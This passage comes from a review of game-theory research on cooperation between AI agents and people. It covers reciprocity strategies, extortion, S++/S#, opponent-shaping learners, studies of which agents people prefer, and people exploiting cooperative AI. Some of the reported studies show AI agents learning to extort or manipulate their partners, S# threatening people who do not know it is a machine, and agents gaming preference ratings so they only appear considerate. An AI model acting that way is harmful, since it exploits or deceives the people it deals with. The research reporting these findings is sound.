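Reciprocity can also go wrong between two players who both want to cooperate. Suppose two Tit for Tat players are cooperating and one defects by accident. The other retaliates, the first retaliates for that, and they take turns defecting, which lowers their average from 3 points a round to 2.5. A second accident can leave them both defecting every round until a third accident occurs.

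*Forgiver Triumphs in Alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* measured scores in simulated games where players took turns and sometimes made errors. Two Tit for Tat players averaged 104.5 each, compared with 190 for two players who always meant to cooperate. A strategy that retaliated once and then offered to cooperate again scored 174.8 against itself.

Generous Tit for Tat sometimes cooperates after a defection, but a partner can exploit it if it does so too often. Suppose it forgives with probability g. A partner who defects once and then cooperates again gains 2 points immediately, but has a 1 − g chance of losing 3 points in the next round. In a very long game, the partner gains nothing overall by defecting as long as 3(1 − g) is at least 2, so Generous Tit for Tat can safely forgive up to a third of defections. It has to forgive less if the game might end soon, and if the chance of another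 round, w, is 2/3, it can't forgive at all.

A player using win-stay lose-shift repeats its last move if that earned 3 or 5 points and switches if it earned 0 or 1, regardless of who was to blame. If one of two such players defects by accident, the victim switches to defection and the other player keeps defecting. Both then get 1 point, so both switch back to cooperation.

The table compares these strategies in a long game. The version of Generous Tit for Tat forgives a third of defections.

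| Strategy | Points per round against a steady defector | Two copies after one accidental defection |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 0 | Go on cooperating |
| Never forgive | 1 | Defect for good |
| Tit for Tat | 1 | Take turns defecting |
| Generous Tit for Tat | 2/3 | Cooperate again after two retaliations on average |
| Win-stay lose-shift | 1/2 | Cooperate again after one round of mutual defection |

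Win-stay lose-shift recovers quickly from mistakes, but it cooperates with a steady defector every other round. With these payoffs, it barely deters a selfish partner. Defecting once earns the partner 5 points and then 1, the same total as two rounds of cooperation, so defecting is better if there is any chance that the game will end before the second round. According to *Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints*, the strategy is stable when mistakes are rare and the benefit of cooperation is large enough relative to what the cooperator gives up, but only if the players move simultaneously. This is a serious restriction because people and agents often take turns.

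### Can a caring agent retaliate?

An agent that values its partner's payoff also loses something when it punishes the partner. With λ = 0.5, being exploited is worth 0 + 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 to the agent, mutual defection 1.5 and mutual cooperation 4.5. Compared with being exploited, the agent therefore loses 1 point in a round of retaliation but gains 2 in each later round of restored cooperation. It should retaliate if that is likely to change the partner's behaviour, and stop if it isn't.

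With λ = 1, the same calculation gives 5 for being exploited, 2 for mutual defection and 6 for mutual cooperation. By retaliating, the agent loses 3 points and gains only 1 for each round of cooperation it restores, so retaliation is worthwhile only in a long relationship. Above λ = 1.5, the agent would rather be exploited than have both players cooperate, so it has no reason to retaliate. A designer who wants a caring agent to protect itself therefore has to keep λ moderate or build in retaliation as a rule.

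### Extortion

A strategy that protects an agent from exploitation can also be used to exploit the partner. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that a player in the repeated prisoner's dilemma can use a simple strategy to force a partner to accept an unfair share, which researchers had generally assumed was impossible. The player considers only the previous round and cooperates with probabilities chosen to fix a linear relation between the two players' long-run payoffs, whatever the partner does.

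For example, one extortionate program defects in the first round and then follows these rules:

- If both players cooperated in the last round, it cooperates with probability 9/13.
- If it defected and the partner cooperated, it cooperates with probability 7/13.
- If the partner defected, it defects.

Against a partner who always cooperates, the program cooperates in 7 of 11 rounds on average. It earns about 3.7 points a round and the partner about 1.9. A partner who always defects earns 1 point a round, so a partner who wants points should cooperate every time. But the program's earnings above 1 point a round are three times the partner's.

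Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma*, tested this program and three others on 60 German biology students. Two of the programs were extortionate. The other two were generous, meaning they never came out ahead of a partner in the long run. Each student played 60 rounds for money against one program. The researchers didn't tell the students how long the game would last or whether they were playing a person or a computer. With all four programs, a student could expect to earn the most by always cooperating.

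The extortionate programs earned more than their human partners, but the generous programs earned over 18 percent more than the extortionate ones. Students cooperated in 34 percent of rounds with an extortionate program and 68 percent with a generous one. By the last ten rounds, those rates had risen to 40 and 76 percent. A third of the students facing an extortionate program didn't cooperate at all in those ten rounds.

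Cooperating 10 percent less often with the stronger extortioner cost the students 1.1 cents a round and cost the program 2.9 cents. Hilbe and colleagues interpret this refusal to cooperate as costly punishment, as when people pay to fine free riders. More than half of the participants reported that equality had influenced their decisions, though some may not have realized that cooperating would earn them more money.

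*Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2016) tested whether people would still resist extortion if they had longer to learn and knew they were playing a computer. The researchers assigned 256 students to play the strong extortioner or the strong generous program for 60 or 500 rounds, and told only half of them that their partner was a computer. Extortion outscored generosity only among students who knew this and played 500 rounds. In that group, extortion earned 2.94 points a round and generosity earned 2.26, though students cooperated with the two programs about equally often. In the last 60 rounds, the extortioner averaged 3.13 points, more than it would have earned from constant mutual cooperation.

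When students didn't know that their partner was a computer, generosity earned more than extortion at both lengths, so having more time to learn wasn't enough to make them give in to extortion. Wang and colleagues suggest that people may demand less fairness from a machine. Whatever the reason, people's resistance may not make extortion unprofitable for an AI agent they recognise as a machine, at least in a long relationship. This matters to designers who train an agent to maximise its own payoff, because the agent may learn to extort without being designed to.

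Extortion also pays when one side has more power. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, some players could have a partner replaced. Those who used this power to extort earned 27.1 cents a round and their partners earned 16.1, whereas players who didn't extort and their partners each earned 22.1. D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, found that people succeeded at extortion only in games where it could be part of a Nash equilibrium. In other games, cooperation broke down.

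An agent can protect itself without demanding more than its share. Murase and Baek (2020), in *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity*, divide most classical strategies into "partners", which achieve mutual cooperation, and "rivals", which never let the other player come out ahead. They searched through possible strategies and found some that are both. One, CAPRI, is named after its five rules: cooperate, accept, punish, recover, and defect otherwise. It did very well in simulated populations.

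### S++ and the comparison of 25 algorithms

The prisoner's dilemma is only one of the 144 two-player, two-option games, and an agent that deals with people will meet many of the others. Crandall and colleagues compared 25 algorithms across all 144, over 100, 1,000 and 50,000 rounds. They ranked the algorithms on six measures, including average payoff, worst result and success in populations where better strategies spread.

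Only S++, which Crandall had developed earlier, was among the best algorithms on every measure at every game length, with an average rank of 1.2. A generalised version of Tit for Tat did well in prisoner's dilemmas, but its average rank overall was only 15.3, mainly because it couldn't adapt to its partner in longer games. Bully had an average rank of 4.8, which shows that many of the other algorithms gave in to pressure.

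S++ has a set of ready-made strategies, or experts, and switches between them:

1. It uses the rules of the game to work out possible deals between the players. In the prisoner's dilemma, these include constant mutual cooperation (3 points each) and alternating between mutual cooperation and exploiting the partner (an average of 4 for S++ and 1.5 for the partner).
2. It selects five deals and creates two experts for each. One simply plays its part in the deal. The other also punishes a partner who breaks the deal, until the partner has lost whatever it gained. Three further experts bring the total to 13. One of them learns the best response to the partner's behaviour, and another secures the highest payoff that S++ can guarantee itself.
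3. It estimates each expert's potential, the highest payoff per round that the expert could bring. It then rules out experts whose potential is below its aspiration level, the payoff per round that it currently considers achievable.
4. It picks one of the remaining experts and follows it for several rounds.
5. It moves its aspiration level towards the average payoff it has just received, and returns to step 3.

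The update in step 5 is

new aspiration = k × old aspiration + (1 − k) × average payoff

where k is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose that S++ aspires to 4 points a round, k is 0.9, and the partner responds to every attempt at exploitation by defecting, so that S++ earns only 1. Its aspiration falls to 3.7, 3.43, 3.19 and then 2.97. At that point it will consider an expert that offers mutual cooperation for 3 points a round.

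S++ therefore often starts by trying to bully its partner. Crandall and colleagues illustrate this with Chicken, a game in which each player wants the other to give way but both do worst if neither does. S++ tried to bully a copy of itself, failed, and moved on to fair cooperation. It learned to give way to Bully, and it kept bullying a learning algorithm that could be taught to give way.

S++ finds the deals in step 1 using a weighted sum of the two players' payoffs, much like the objective of a considerate agent, but it chooses among them according to its own payoff alone. It cooperates when doing so gives it a high enough payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma, one of its experts quickly learns to defect against a partner who always cooperates. A person who was considerate towards S++ from the start could therefore do worse than one who stood up to it.

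Crandall and colleagues then paired S++ with people in four repeated games of at least 50 rounds. S++ and its human partners cooperated in fewer than 30 percent of rounds. According to their preprint, people in the same studies cooperated with one another no more often.

### Adding cheap talk

People often establish cooperation through cheap talk, which means non-binding messages that don't directly change anyone's payoff. Most learning algorithms can't produce useful messages, because their strategies consist of numbers that don't translate into plans. But each S++ expert follows a plan that a person could understand, such as "we both cooperate, and I punish you if you don't". Crandall and colleagues used these plans to build S# (pronounced "S sharp"), which adds communication to S++ in two ways.

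S# chooses messages from a fixed list of 19 types to match what its current expert is doing. With an expert that punishes, it proposes the deal and threatens to retaliate if the partner breaks it. As the game goes on, it sends praise, complaints, a warning of punishment or an offer of forgiveness. BYU News' *Let's make a deal* gives examples such as "Sweet. We are getting rich!" after successful cooperation and "Curse you!" after a betrayal.

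S# also uses the partner's messages. If the partner proposes a deal, S# considers only experts that are compatible with the deal and whose potential meets its aspiration level. If none qualify, it ignores the proposal and chooses as S++ would. A partner could abuse this by repeatedly promising to cooperate and then defecting, so S# gives less weight to messages from partners who break their own proposals. It also stops sending messages when a partner repeatedly ignores its proposals.

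Crandall and colleagues ran three studies with 220 participants and 472 repeated games in total. In the last study, 66 volunteers played Chicken, the prisoner's dilemma and the Alternator Game. They played against each other or against S# through a computer that hid their partner's identity. In some conditions, both players could send messages from the fixed list before each round.

Without messages, people didn't cooperate often, whether they played with each other or with S#. With messages, both kinds of pair cooperated about twice as much. Participants rated S# and human partners similarly for intelligence, clear intentions and useful messages, and many couldn't tell whether their partner was S# or a person. S# sent more threats and hostile messages than people did, while people sent more praise, so friendliness can't explain its success.

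Messages also helped in a more complicated game, where two players took turns choosing blocks from a shared set and scored points for valid combinations. Players could get 18 points each in every round, or average 25 each by alternating who got the best combination, which gave one player 40 points and the other 10. An early version of S#, which could not respond to messages, earned substantially more with people when it could send them.

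These experiments show what S# can do when people don't know that it is a machine. They are weaker evidence about an agent that has to disclose that it is a machine, since people might then respond differently to the same threat or promise.

### Honesty and loyalty

Two copies of S# cooperated more reliably than two people, even when the people could talk. Crandall and colleagues attribute most of this difference to two human habits. Many people defected after cooperation was established, and almost all of them earned less as a result. Many also broke promises, and Crandall told BYU News that about half of the participants lied at some point.

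S# usually keeps its promises because its messages describe its current expert's planned moves. It is loyal because it is unlikely to switch experts once mutual cooperation meets its aspiration level. Crandall and colleagues estimated that pairs of people would have cooperated almost as much as pairs of S# if everyone had kept their word and continued cooperating once cooperation was established. The estimate assumes that people would otherwise have behaved the same, but honest partners might also have made them more trusting or easier to exploit.

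S#'s designers built in honesty, and loyalty was profitable in these games. That is a more accurate account than Crandall's, who described the algorithm to BYU News as "learning that moral characteristics are good". If S#'s partner tolerated exploitation, the same rule for choosing experts would make S# loyal to an unfair arrangement.

### Agents that learn to reciprocate

To use Tit for Tat, a player must be able to tell which moves count as cooperation. In a game like Coins, whether a move is cooperative depends on whose coin the player is heading for and what else they could be doing. In 2017, Adam Lerer and Alexander Peysakhovich proposed a version of Tit for Tat for such games. They trained one policy to maximise the players' combined payoff and another to maximise only the agent's own. The agent starts with the cooperative policy and estimates how much its partner has gained by departing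 from that policy. When this gain gets too large, the agent switches to the selfish policy long enough to cancel the gain, and then cooperates again.

The method compares the partner's actions with what a trained cooperative policy would have done, so a person who takes the wrong coin because they are still learning the rules can look like a free rider. Raising the threshold for retaliation would give beginners more leeway, but it would also let a deliberate exploiter take more.

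Lerer and Peysakhovich's agent reciprocates because its designers programmed it to. Jakob Foerster and colleagues showed in 2018 that selfish agents could learn to reciprocate if they took into account that their partners were learning too. Ordinary learners treat the partner's current policy as fixed. When two of them play the repeated prisoner's dilemma, they usually end up defecting, because defection pays more against any fixed move. Foerster and colleagues' method, learning with opponent-learning awareness (LOLA), has the agent maximise

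own payoff(own policy, partner's policy + partner's next learning step)

The agent's policy affects what the partner learns. If the agent rewards cooperation and punishes defection, the partner becomes more cooperative at its next learning step, which benefits the agent. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, pairs of LOLA agents mostly learned to play something like Tit for Tat.

But an agent that can shape how its partner learns can also use that ability to exploit the partner. In 2022, Chris Lu and colleagues trained an agent to influence its partners over many rounds of learning, without needing to know the partners' learning rule. Against ordinary learners in the prisoner's dilemma, the agent learned the extortion strategy that Press and Dyson had described. When two such agents shaped each other, they learned to cooperate.

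In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2025), Alexander Meulemans and colleagues trained agents that use long records of past play to see how a partner's behaviour is changing, and adjust their own policy to influence it. Agents trained only with ordinary learners learned to extort them. Agents trained with a mixture of ordinary learners and agents like themselves learned to cooperate with each other, because each could resist the other's extortion. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) reports similar cooperation among agents that were trained with a wide variety of partners and not told how those partners learned.

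Advantage alignment, which Juan Duque and colleagues presented in 2025, achieves a similar effect with a simpler calculation. In reinforcement learning, an action's advantage is how much better it is than the agent would expect on average. The method multiplies the agent's past advantages by the partner's present one and adds the result to the agent's training signal. Training then favours actions that benefit the partner if the interaction has gone well for the agent so far, and actions that harm the partner if it has gone badly.

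The term therefore works like a caring coefficient λ that changes with how the agent has fared and can become negative. The agent still pursues only its own long-run payoff, and it helps or harms its partner to influence what the partner learns. Like S++, it can be a reliable partner to someone who can push back, but a person who can't is in the same position as Meulemans and colleagues' ordinary learners, whom selfish agents learned to extort.

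## Do people prefer considerate AI partners, and does considerateness cost performance?

People can often stop dealing with an agent they dislike, so their preferences partly determine which agents they keep using. Two groups of researchers found that people clearly preferred considerate agents, one in a game where the person's and the agent's interests conflicted and the other in a game with a shared goal. In the shared-goal game, the team lost few or no points when the agent merely kept out of the person's way, but other ways of being considerate could lower its score more.

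### Warm and cold partners in Coins

In the Coins game, a player who takes a coin of the other player's colour gains 1 point and makes the other lose 2. McKee and colleagues trained selfish agents with an SVO of 0° and prosocial agents with an SVO of 45° (λ = 1 in their version of the formula). A prosocial agent values taking its partner's coin at 1 − 2 = −1, so it leaves the coin alone.

The researchers also made a clumsy version of each agent by replacing half its moves with random ones. They expected the prosocial agents to seem warm and the agents without random moves to seem competent. Social psychologists regard these as the two main dimensions on which people judge others. Roughly, warmth is whether someone means well, and competence is whether they can do what they set out to do.

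In the first study, 101 people each played twelve one-minute rounds and earned 10 cents a point. After each round, they rated how warm, well-intentioned, competent and intelligent their partner was. After every second round, they said which of their last two partners they preferred. The second study repeated this with 99 people and payoffs that were never negative. A player now got 3 points for collecting any coin, and the other player got 2 if the coin matched the collector's colour and 0 if it didn't.

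The third study used partner choice, a method from biology and economics that gives people the option of leaving. Each of 301 people played one round with one agent, then chose whether to play the next round with it or alone. Points were worth money, so people had a reason to choose what they wanted rather than what they thought the researchers hoped to see.

People rated the prosocial agents far warmer than the selfish ones (2.5 against 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 4 in the first study) and the steady agents more competent than the clumsy ones (2.5 against 2.0). The table gives odds ratios for how these impressions and people's own scores affected their preferences.

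| | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 (partner choice) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth, per rating point | 2.23 | 2.63 | 2.10 |
| Competence, per rating point | 0.78 | 0.81 | No clear effect |
| Own score, per game point | 1.12 | 1.06 | 1.06 |
| Warmth, per standard deviation | 3.02 | 5.56 | 2.27 |
| Own score, per standard deviation | 2.13 | 1.50 | 1.47 |

An odds ratio above 1 means that people were more likely to choose an agent with a higher value. For example, with an odds ratio of 2.23 for warmth, someone equally likely to choose either of two agents would have a 69 percent chance of choosing one of them, up from 50 percent, if it seemed a point warmer. The last two rows give the effect of a typical difference (one standard deviation) in warmth and in score, so that the two can be compared.

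People preferred agents they had scored more with, but their ratings of an agent's warmth predicted their choices better than score did in all three studies. However, the design favoured warmth in this comparison. The screen listed only the three most recent coins and never showed a total, so people had to guess how well they were doing. Each person also rated the agent's warmth shortly before choosing, so someone who had enjoyed a round may have rated the partner as warm for that reason. The agents' SVO is better evidence, because the researchers set it. In the first two studies, people preferred the prosocial agents to the selfish ones, whether the agents were steady or clumsy.

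McKee and colleagues had not expected competence to count against an agent. It probably did because a skilled selfish agent takes more of its partner's coins than a clumsy one. People preferred the clumsy selfish agent to the skilled selfish one, and in the first two studies they rated selfish agents as slightly more competent than prosocial ones. These results therefore don't show that people dislike competence in general.

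The change in payoffs also matters for the choice of baseline. In the first study, an agent that took its partner's coin left the partner 2 points worse off than if the agent had left the coin alone. In the second and third, the partner lost only the chance to collect the coin for 3 points. People still found the selfish agents cold, which suggests that they also minded losing an opportunity, or what the behaviour implied about the agent's intentions.

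Some of them minded a great deal. One participant wrote of feeling "anger and hatred" towards a selfish agent and wanting to erase it from the game. Others felt guilty about having taken points from the prosocial agents. (Whether people exploit kind machines is the subject of the next section.)

### A teammate that keeps out of the way

In *Human-AI Collaboration*, Mayer, Song and colleagues (2025) gave a person and an agent the shared goal of getting the highest possible team score. The two players moved around a circular area and caught moving targets worth up to 15 points each. When the person clicked on a target, the program steered them to where they could intercept it. The screen marked the target each player was chasing and showed both players' scores and the team's. Honda's research institute funded the study and helped design and analyze it.

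Each of 287 people played three-minute rounds with two of five agents, once with at most 5 targets on the screen and once with at most 15. They then chose the agent they preferred. Each agent's percentage is how often people chose it over the other agent they played with.

| Agent | How it chooses targets | Few targets | Many targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorant | Plans the best route through up to three targets, whatever the person is chasing | 20% | 23% |
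| Omit | Plans the same way, but leaves out targets that the person is on course to catch | 65% | 62% |
| Divide | Like Omit, but considers only targets it can catch in the half of the area away from the person | 49% | 68% |
| Delay | Like Omit, but pauses before each new target for about as long as the person does | 50% | 54% |
| Bottom-Feeder | Like Omit, but goes for the least valuable targets | 67% | 44% |

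Mayer and colleagues built consideration into these agents as rules about which targets to pursue, with no caring coefficient or estimate of what the person wants. Omit differs from Ignorant only in leaving the person's targets alone, so comparing the two is the simplest test of whether people value this. After playing with both, 82 percent of people preferred Omit when there were few targets, and 71 percent did when there were many.

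People don't always prefer the agent that gives up the most. When targets were scarce, Bottom-Feeder left the valuable ones to the person and was the most popular agent. When targets were plentiful, it spent its time on ones that were hardly worth catching. People then rated it as less competent than any other agent, and 84 percent of those who compared it with Omit preferred Omit. They seem to have wanted a teammate that did its share, even though their own scores were slightly higher with Bottom-Feeder than with any other agent.

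To find out what drove the choices, Mayer and colleagues tested several measures of what happened in the game. They report the strength of the evidence as Bayes factors, which measure how much better a model fits the data with an effect than without it. By convention, a value above 10 is strong evidence.

Neither the person's score nor the agent's score had a clear effect on which agents people preferred. But people preferred agents whose score was close to their own, with a Bayes factor of 7 for few targets and 272 for many. They minded falling behind the agent more than getting ahead of it, as Fehr and Schmidt's theory of inequity aversion predicts. With few targets, people also avoided agents that caught targets the person had been chasing (Bayes factor over 8,000). With many targets, the Bayes factor was only 2.5, probably because a person who lost a target could easily find another.

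The results for the Delay agent give some reason to doubt that people wanted equal scores for their own sake. Delay pauses to bring its performance closer to the person's, and with few targets, people scored more with it than with any other agent. But when people compared it with Omit, which doesn't pause, 77 percent preferred Omit with few targets and 65 percent with many. Only about 29 people compared each pair of agents, so these percentages are imprecise. Still, people may have disliked a large score gap mainly as a sign that the agent was crowding them out, and may not have wanted a partner that slowed down to match them.

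Measures of what happened in the game correctly predicted 62 percent of people's choices, while people's ratings of the agents predicted more than 80 percent. The most informative ratings included whether the agent felt like a teammate, was fun to play with and understood what the person was trying to do. As in Coins, people gave these ratings just before they chose. Higher competence ratings again did not make an agent more popular.

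### What considerateness cost the team

With few targets, teams with Ignorant scored best, closely followed by teams with Omit. With many targets, teams with Omit were slightly ahead, but the difference was too small to be clear. Mayer and colleagues present this as early evidence that a considerate agent can improve a team's performance, but the result doesn't support that claim because it is consistent with a small gain, a small loss or no difference.

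The agent's behaviour had a much clearer effect on who got the points. Ignorant scored more than any other agent, and people scored less with it than with any other. When there were few targets, people scored more with each of the four considerate agents than with Ignorant.

A target is worth the same to the team whoever catches it, so leaving one to the person lowers the team's expected score only if the person might miss it and the agent can't make up the difference by catching another. Suppose a person is chasing a 10-point target and has an 80 percent chance of catching it, while the agent is sure to catch it. If the agent takes it, the team gets 10 points and the person has made the trip for nothing. If the agent catches a 4-point target instead, the team can expect 0.8 × 10 + 4 = 12 points. But if the agent can't reach any other target, the team can expect only 8. This would explain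 why Omit's teams were slightly behind when targets were scarce.

Other ways of being considerate lowered the team's score more. When there were few targets, people liked Bottom-Feeder most, but its teams scored lower than those with Ignorant or Omit. Ignorant's teams scored slightly higher than Omit's, but Ignorant was the least popular agent. Omit came close to the best on both score and popularity.

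Coins is designed so that considerateness raises the pair's total score. But leaving a coin lowers the agent's own score, so a designer who measured only that score would count considerateness as a failure.

An agent can also score better without people liking it less. In Hong and colleagues' Overcooked experiments, *influence* over a team sometimes meant blocking a person's path. *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026) also describes a training method based on influence. Teams with agents trained this way scored higher, and participants rated these agents about as well as others, or better, on measures such as trust and the balance of work.

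### When competence makes an agent more popular

A later experiment with robots found that people wanted competence as well as warmth. Miyauchi, Groß and Chen (2026), in *Warmth and Competence in the Swarm*, simulated teams of ten robots that searched a room for a hidden area and tried to gather there as quickly as possible. When a robot found the area, it could spend up to 16 seconds telling its neighbours the location before going there itself. The researchers varied this time, the robots' speed and how far apart they kept.

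Ninety people watched the teams online and rated them. The longer the robots spent sharing the location, the warmer people found them. Several participants said they had looked for robots that helped others before finishing the task themselves. Warmth (standardised effect 0.74) and competence (0.92) both made people like the idea of working with a team. How quickly the team actually finished had an effect of only 0.12.

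This seems to contradict the result from Coins, but a competent partner in that game could use its skill against the person. The robots here had only the goal that Miyauchi and colleagues had told people to judge them by, so greater skill threatened nobody. If this explanation is right, people value competence when an agent's interests agree with theirs and become wary of it when those interests conflict.

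The evidence is limited because the people who stated a preference had only watched the robots and had nothing at stake. In a second study, 16 people each steered one of the robots. Their impressions of each team's warmth and competence were similar to those in the first study, but the researchers asked about the sense of joint effort, not about preferences.

In a game of pure common interest, people also tended to prefer the agent whose teams scored higher. In *Controllable Complementarity* (McDonald and Gonzalez, 2025), 59 people played Overcooked with two agents, one of which had been trained with a wider range of behaviour. That agent's teams delivered more soup in four of five kitchens, and people preferred it in the same four. Score may therefore matter a good deal to people's preferences when agents differ mainly in skill, and less when one of them gets in the person's way.

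### Does partner choice pick out the partner that serves people best?

In Coins, people had good reason to like the prosocial agents, which took fewer of their coins. But people can also choose partners that don't benefit them.

In a second experiment, McDonald and Gonzalez let 116 people adjust how much an agent delivered soup and how much it filled the pots. People also played with agents whose settings they could see but not change, and with agents whose settings they couldn't see. They earned a bonus for each soup, and after three rounds with each kind of agent, most chose the adjustable one for a final round. At equal scores, they also found it more effective and enjoyable than an agent with fixed settings.

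In three of the five kitchens, people tended to encourage one job and discourage the other, even though other settings scored as well or better. McDonald and Gonzalez take this as a sign that people wanted a predictable partner more than the highest score. But before the final choice, each person had tried at most three of the nine combinations of settings in a given kitchen, so some may not have known which was best.

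The gap was clearest in *Miscalibrated trust hinders effective partner choices in human-AI collectives* (Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025), an experiment that used a version of the trust game. A person could keep 10 points or send them to one of two candidates. Points that were sent were tripled, and each candidate decided privately how much of the tripled sum to return. Before the person chose, the candidates could send a message to make their case. Some candidates were people and others were bots running on OpenAI's language model GPT-4o.

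When nobody knew that bots were taking part, they returned about 19 of the 30 points on average, while human candidates returned about 11. Yet people who gave their points away chose a human candidate 53 percent of the time. They missed the best available option in 43 percent of rounds, compared with 32 percent in groups without bots.

Jiang and colleagues also asked people how much they expected each candidate to return, and found no bias against bots after accounting for these expectations. People had noticed that some candidates were generous but hadn't worked out which. They expected the bots to return about 14 points, which was 5 too few, and by the last round they expected about 4 too many from the human candidates.

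In a second study, some participants saw labels showing which candidates were bots. At first, they chose the bots less often than the human candidates, but over ten rounds they learned how generous the bots were and came to choose them more often. *Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners* (Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025), a longer account with three experiments and 975 participants, reports the same pattern.

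A researcher who had measured partner choice after the first round would have concluded that people preferred human partners. Short experiments in general can mislead in this way. McKee and colleagues measured partner choice after one minute of play, and Mayer and colleagues after three minutes with each agent. First impressions of an agent's considerateness may last for months, but these experiments can't show whether they do.

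Preferences also depend on the options people are given. In McKee and colleagues' third study, the alternative to playing with an agent was playing alone. Someone who prefers a warm agent to no partner might still prefer a human partner. According to the meta-analysis *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (2025), people rate agents as less likeable and less competent than human partners who perform equally well.

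People can also turn down help that would benefit them. In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), participants in a multiparty negotiation could use an AI advisor, coach or delegate. AI agents trading among themselves bargained better than people did, but participants didn't reliably use them. Those with an advisor or coach often changed or ignored its proposals to fit more cautious social norms, which reduced the gains. They may have misjudged their interests or cared about those norms for reasons that the payoffs didn't include.

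None of these experiments took place at work. McKee and colleagues and Mayer and colleagues recruited Americans through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay, and their participants could earn a few dollars. At work, an employee may be unable to refuse an agent, and it may have lasting effects on their skills, reputation or chances of promotion. An agent that takes over all the difficult tasks might be pleasant to work with but bad for the person's career.

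Partner choice also excludes people who are affected by an agent but didn't choose it. A driver can't pick the self-driving car in the next lane, and the students who use the kitchen after the robot chef has finished didn't order the dinner. Even the person who chose the agent can only react to what they notice. If the robot keeps peanut traces out of a jar, the student with the allergy will probably never know.

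McKee and colleagues suggest that developers could train agents to maximise people's preferences directly, but warn that a measure often stops being a good one once it becomes a target. An agent trained this way might learn merely to look considerate. In the swarm experiment, robots seemed warmer to people the longer they spent sharing the location, so a team trained on such ratings might keep sharing it after every robot nearby already knew it.

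## Do people return an AI's cooperation or exploit it?

People can like a considerate agent and still take advantage of it. Researchers have often found that people cooperate less with a partner they believe to be a machine than with a person, a tendency known as the machine penalty. The evidence is strongest when people meet the machine only once and can't talk to it. In an experiment where people could talk to an AI and played many rounds with it, they cooperated at least as much as they did with another person.

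Reviewing this research in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026) call the penalty a recurrent finding but conclude that AI does not consistently weaken or strengthen cooperation. They also distinguish responding to a partner's actions from feeling obliged to return its cooperation. Someone can count on a machine to cooperate without feeling that they owe it anything.

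### Expecting cooperation without returning it

The penalty has two obvious explanations. People might defect to protect themselves because they expect an AI to be selfish, or they might expect it to cooperate but be more willing to exploit it than they would a person. In *Algorithm exploitation*, Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) tested both explanations in nine experiments with people recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks. Each person played a game once, for money, with either an anonymous person or an AI that cooperated about as often as people had in the same game.

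The clearest test was a version of the trust game. The first player can end the game, which gives both players 30 points, or let the second player choose between 70 points each and 100 points for themselves with nothing for the first player. The second player already knows that the first has cooperated, so mistrust is no reason to take the 100 points. 75 percent of second players shared with a person, but only 34 percent did with an AI.

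| Game | Cooperated with a person | Cooperated with an AI | Expected a person to cooperate | Expected an AI to cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, first player | 74% | 78% | 56% | 55% |
| Trust, second player | 75% | 34% | 79% | 83% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 49% | 36% | 59% | 52% |
| Chicken | 69% | 56% | 67% | 70% |
| Stag Hunt | 86% | 80% | 78% | 79% |

In every game, people expected about as much cooperation from the AI as from a person. They cooperated less with the AI only where they could gain by exploiting a cooperative partner. First players in the trust game can't do that, and they trusted the AI as often as they trusted people.

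The Stag Hunt game tests whether people just want to beat machines. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 50 points instead of 100, but the cooperator gets nothing. Few people were willing to give up points to finish ahead of either a human or an AI partner. Where people do cooperate less with AI, it also doesn't look like ordinary bias against outsiders. According to Karpus and colleagues, people cooperate less with members of other groups because they expect less cooperation from them.

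In the trust game, the first player may hand over the decision only in the hope of getting 70 points, so the researchers designed another game, Reciprocity, to remove that motive. The person first passes the decision to the partner. The partner can then end the game or pass the decision back, but can't earn more by passing it back. If the partner does pass it back, the person chooses between $1 each and $2 for themselves. At that point, 43 percent of people shared with a human partner and 22 percent shared with an AI.

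Caring about the partner's payoff can't easily explain why people shared in Reciprocity. The two players get $2 in total whether or not one shares, so a person whose caring coefficient λ is below 1 would keep it all. (In the trust game, a person prefers sharing once 70 + 70λ exceeds 100, which requires a λ of only about 0.43.) Those who shared were more likely repaying a kindness or avoiding an unequal outcome, and fewer people shared when the partner was a machine.

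The results are less secure for the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken than for the trust game. Karpus and colleagues used one-sided tests, which look for a difference in only one direction, and obtained p-values of .028 and .025. With two-sided tests, both results would narrowly miss the usual threshold of .05, while the trust game result would still pass.

### Guilt and culture

People who had exploited the partner in Reciprocity felt much less guilty if it was an AI. This may be why people exploited AIs more readily, since guilt can stop people from cheating even a stranger. However, some participants in the Coins experiments did feel guilty towards prosocial AI agents.

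In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025) repeated the trust game and the prisoner's dilemma with 600 people in Japan and compared the results with the earlier ones from the United States.

| Share who cooperated | With a person | With an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, second player, United States | 75% | 34% |
| Trust, second player, Japan | 66% | 56% |
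| Prisoner's dilemma, United States | 49% | 36% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, Japan | 41% | 42% |

On a scale from 0 to 6, people in Japan who had exploited an AI rated their guilt at 2.5 on average, compared with 0.7 in the United States. Americans who had exploited a person averaged 1.5. In Japan, people felt about equally bad whether they had exploited a person or an AI.

Karpus and colleagues' data don't establish their conclusion that the exploitation of AI is absent in Japan. When they combined the two games, 69 percent of the relevant participants in Japan cooperated with a person and 61 percent with an AI. That difference is not statistically significant, but the study had only a 23 percent chance of detecting a difference of that size. The study provides better evidence that the gap is smaller in Japan than in the United States, though this was clear only in the trust game. The two countries'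 samples also came from different websites at different times, so culture may not be the only reason for the difference.

The study also does not show that guilt made people in Japan more cooperative, because it measured guilt after the choice and only compared people who had already exploited their partner. The researchers suggest that people in Japan may be more inclined to believe that robots have feelings, or to think of a human who would benefit from the machine's success.

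### Who gets the machine's earnings?

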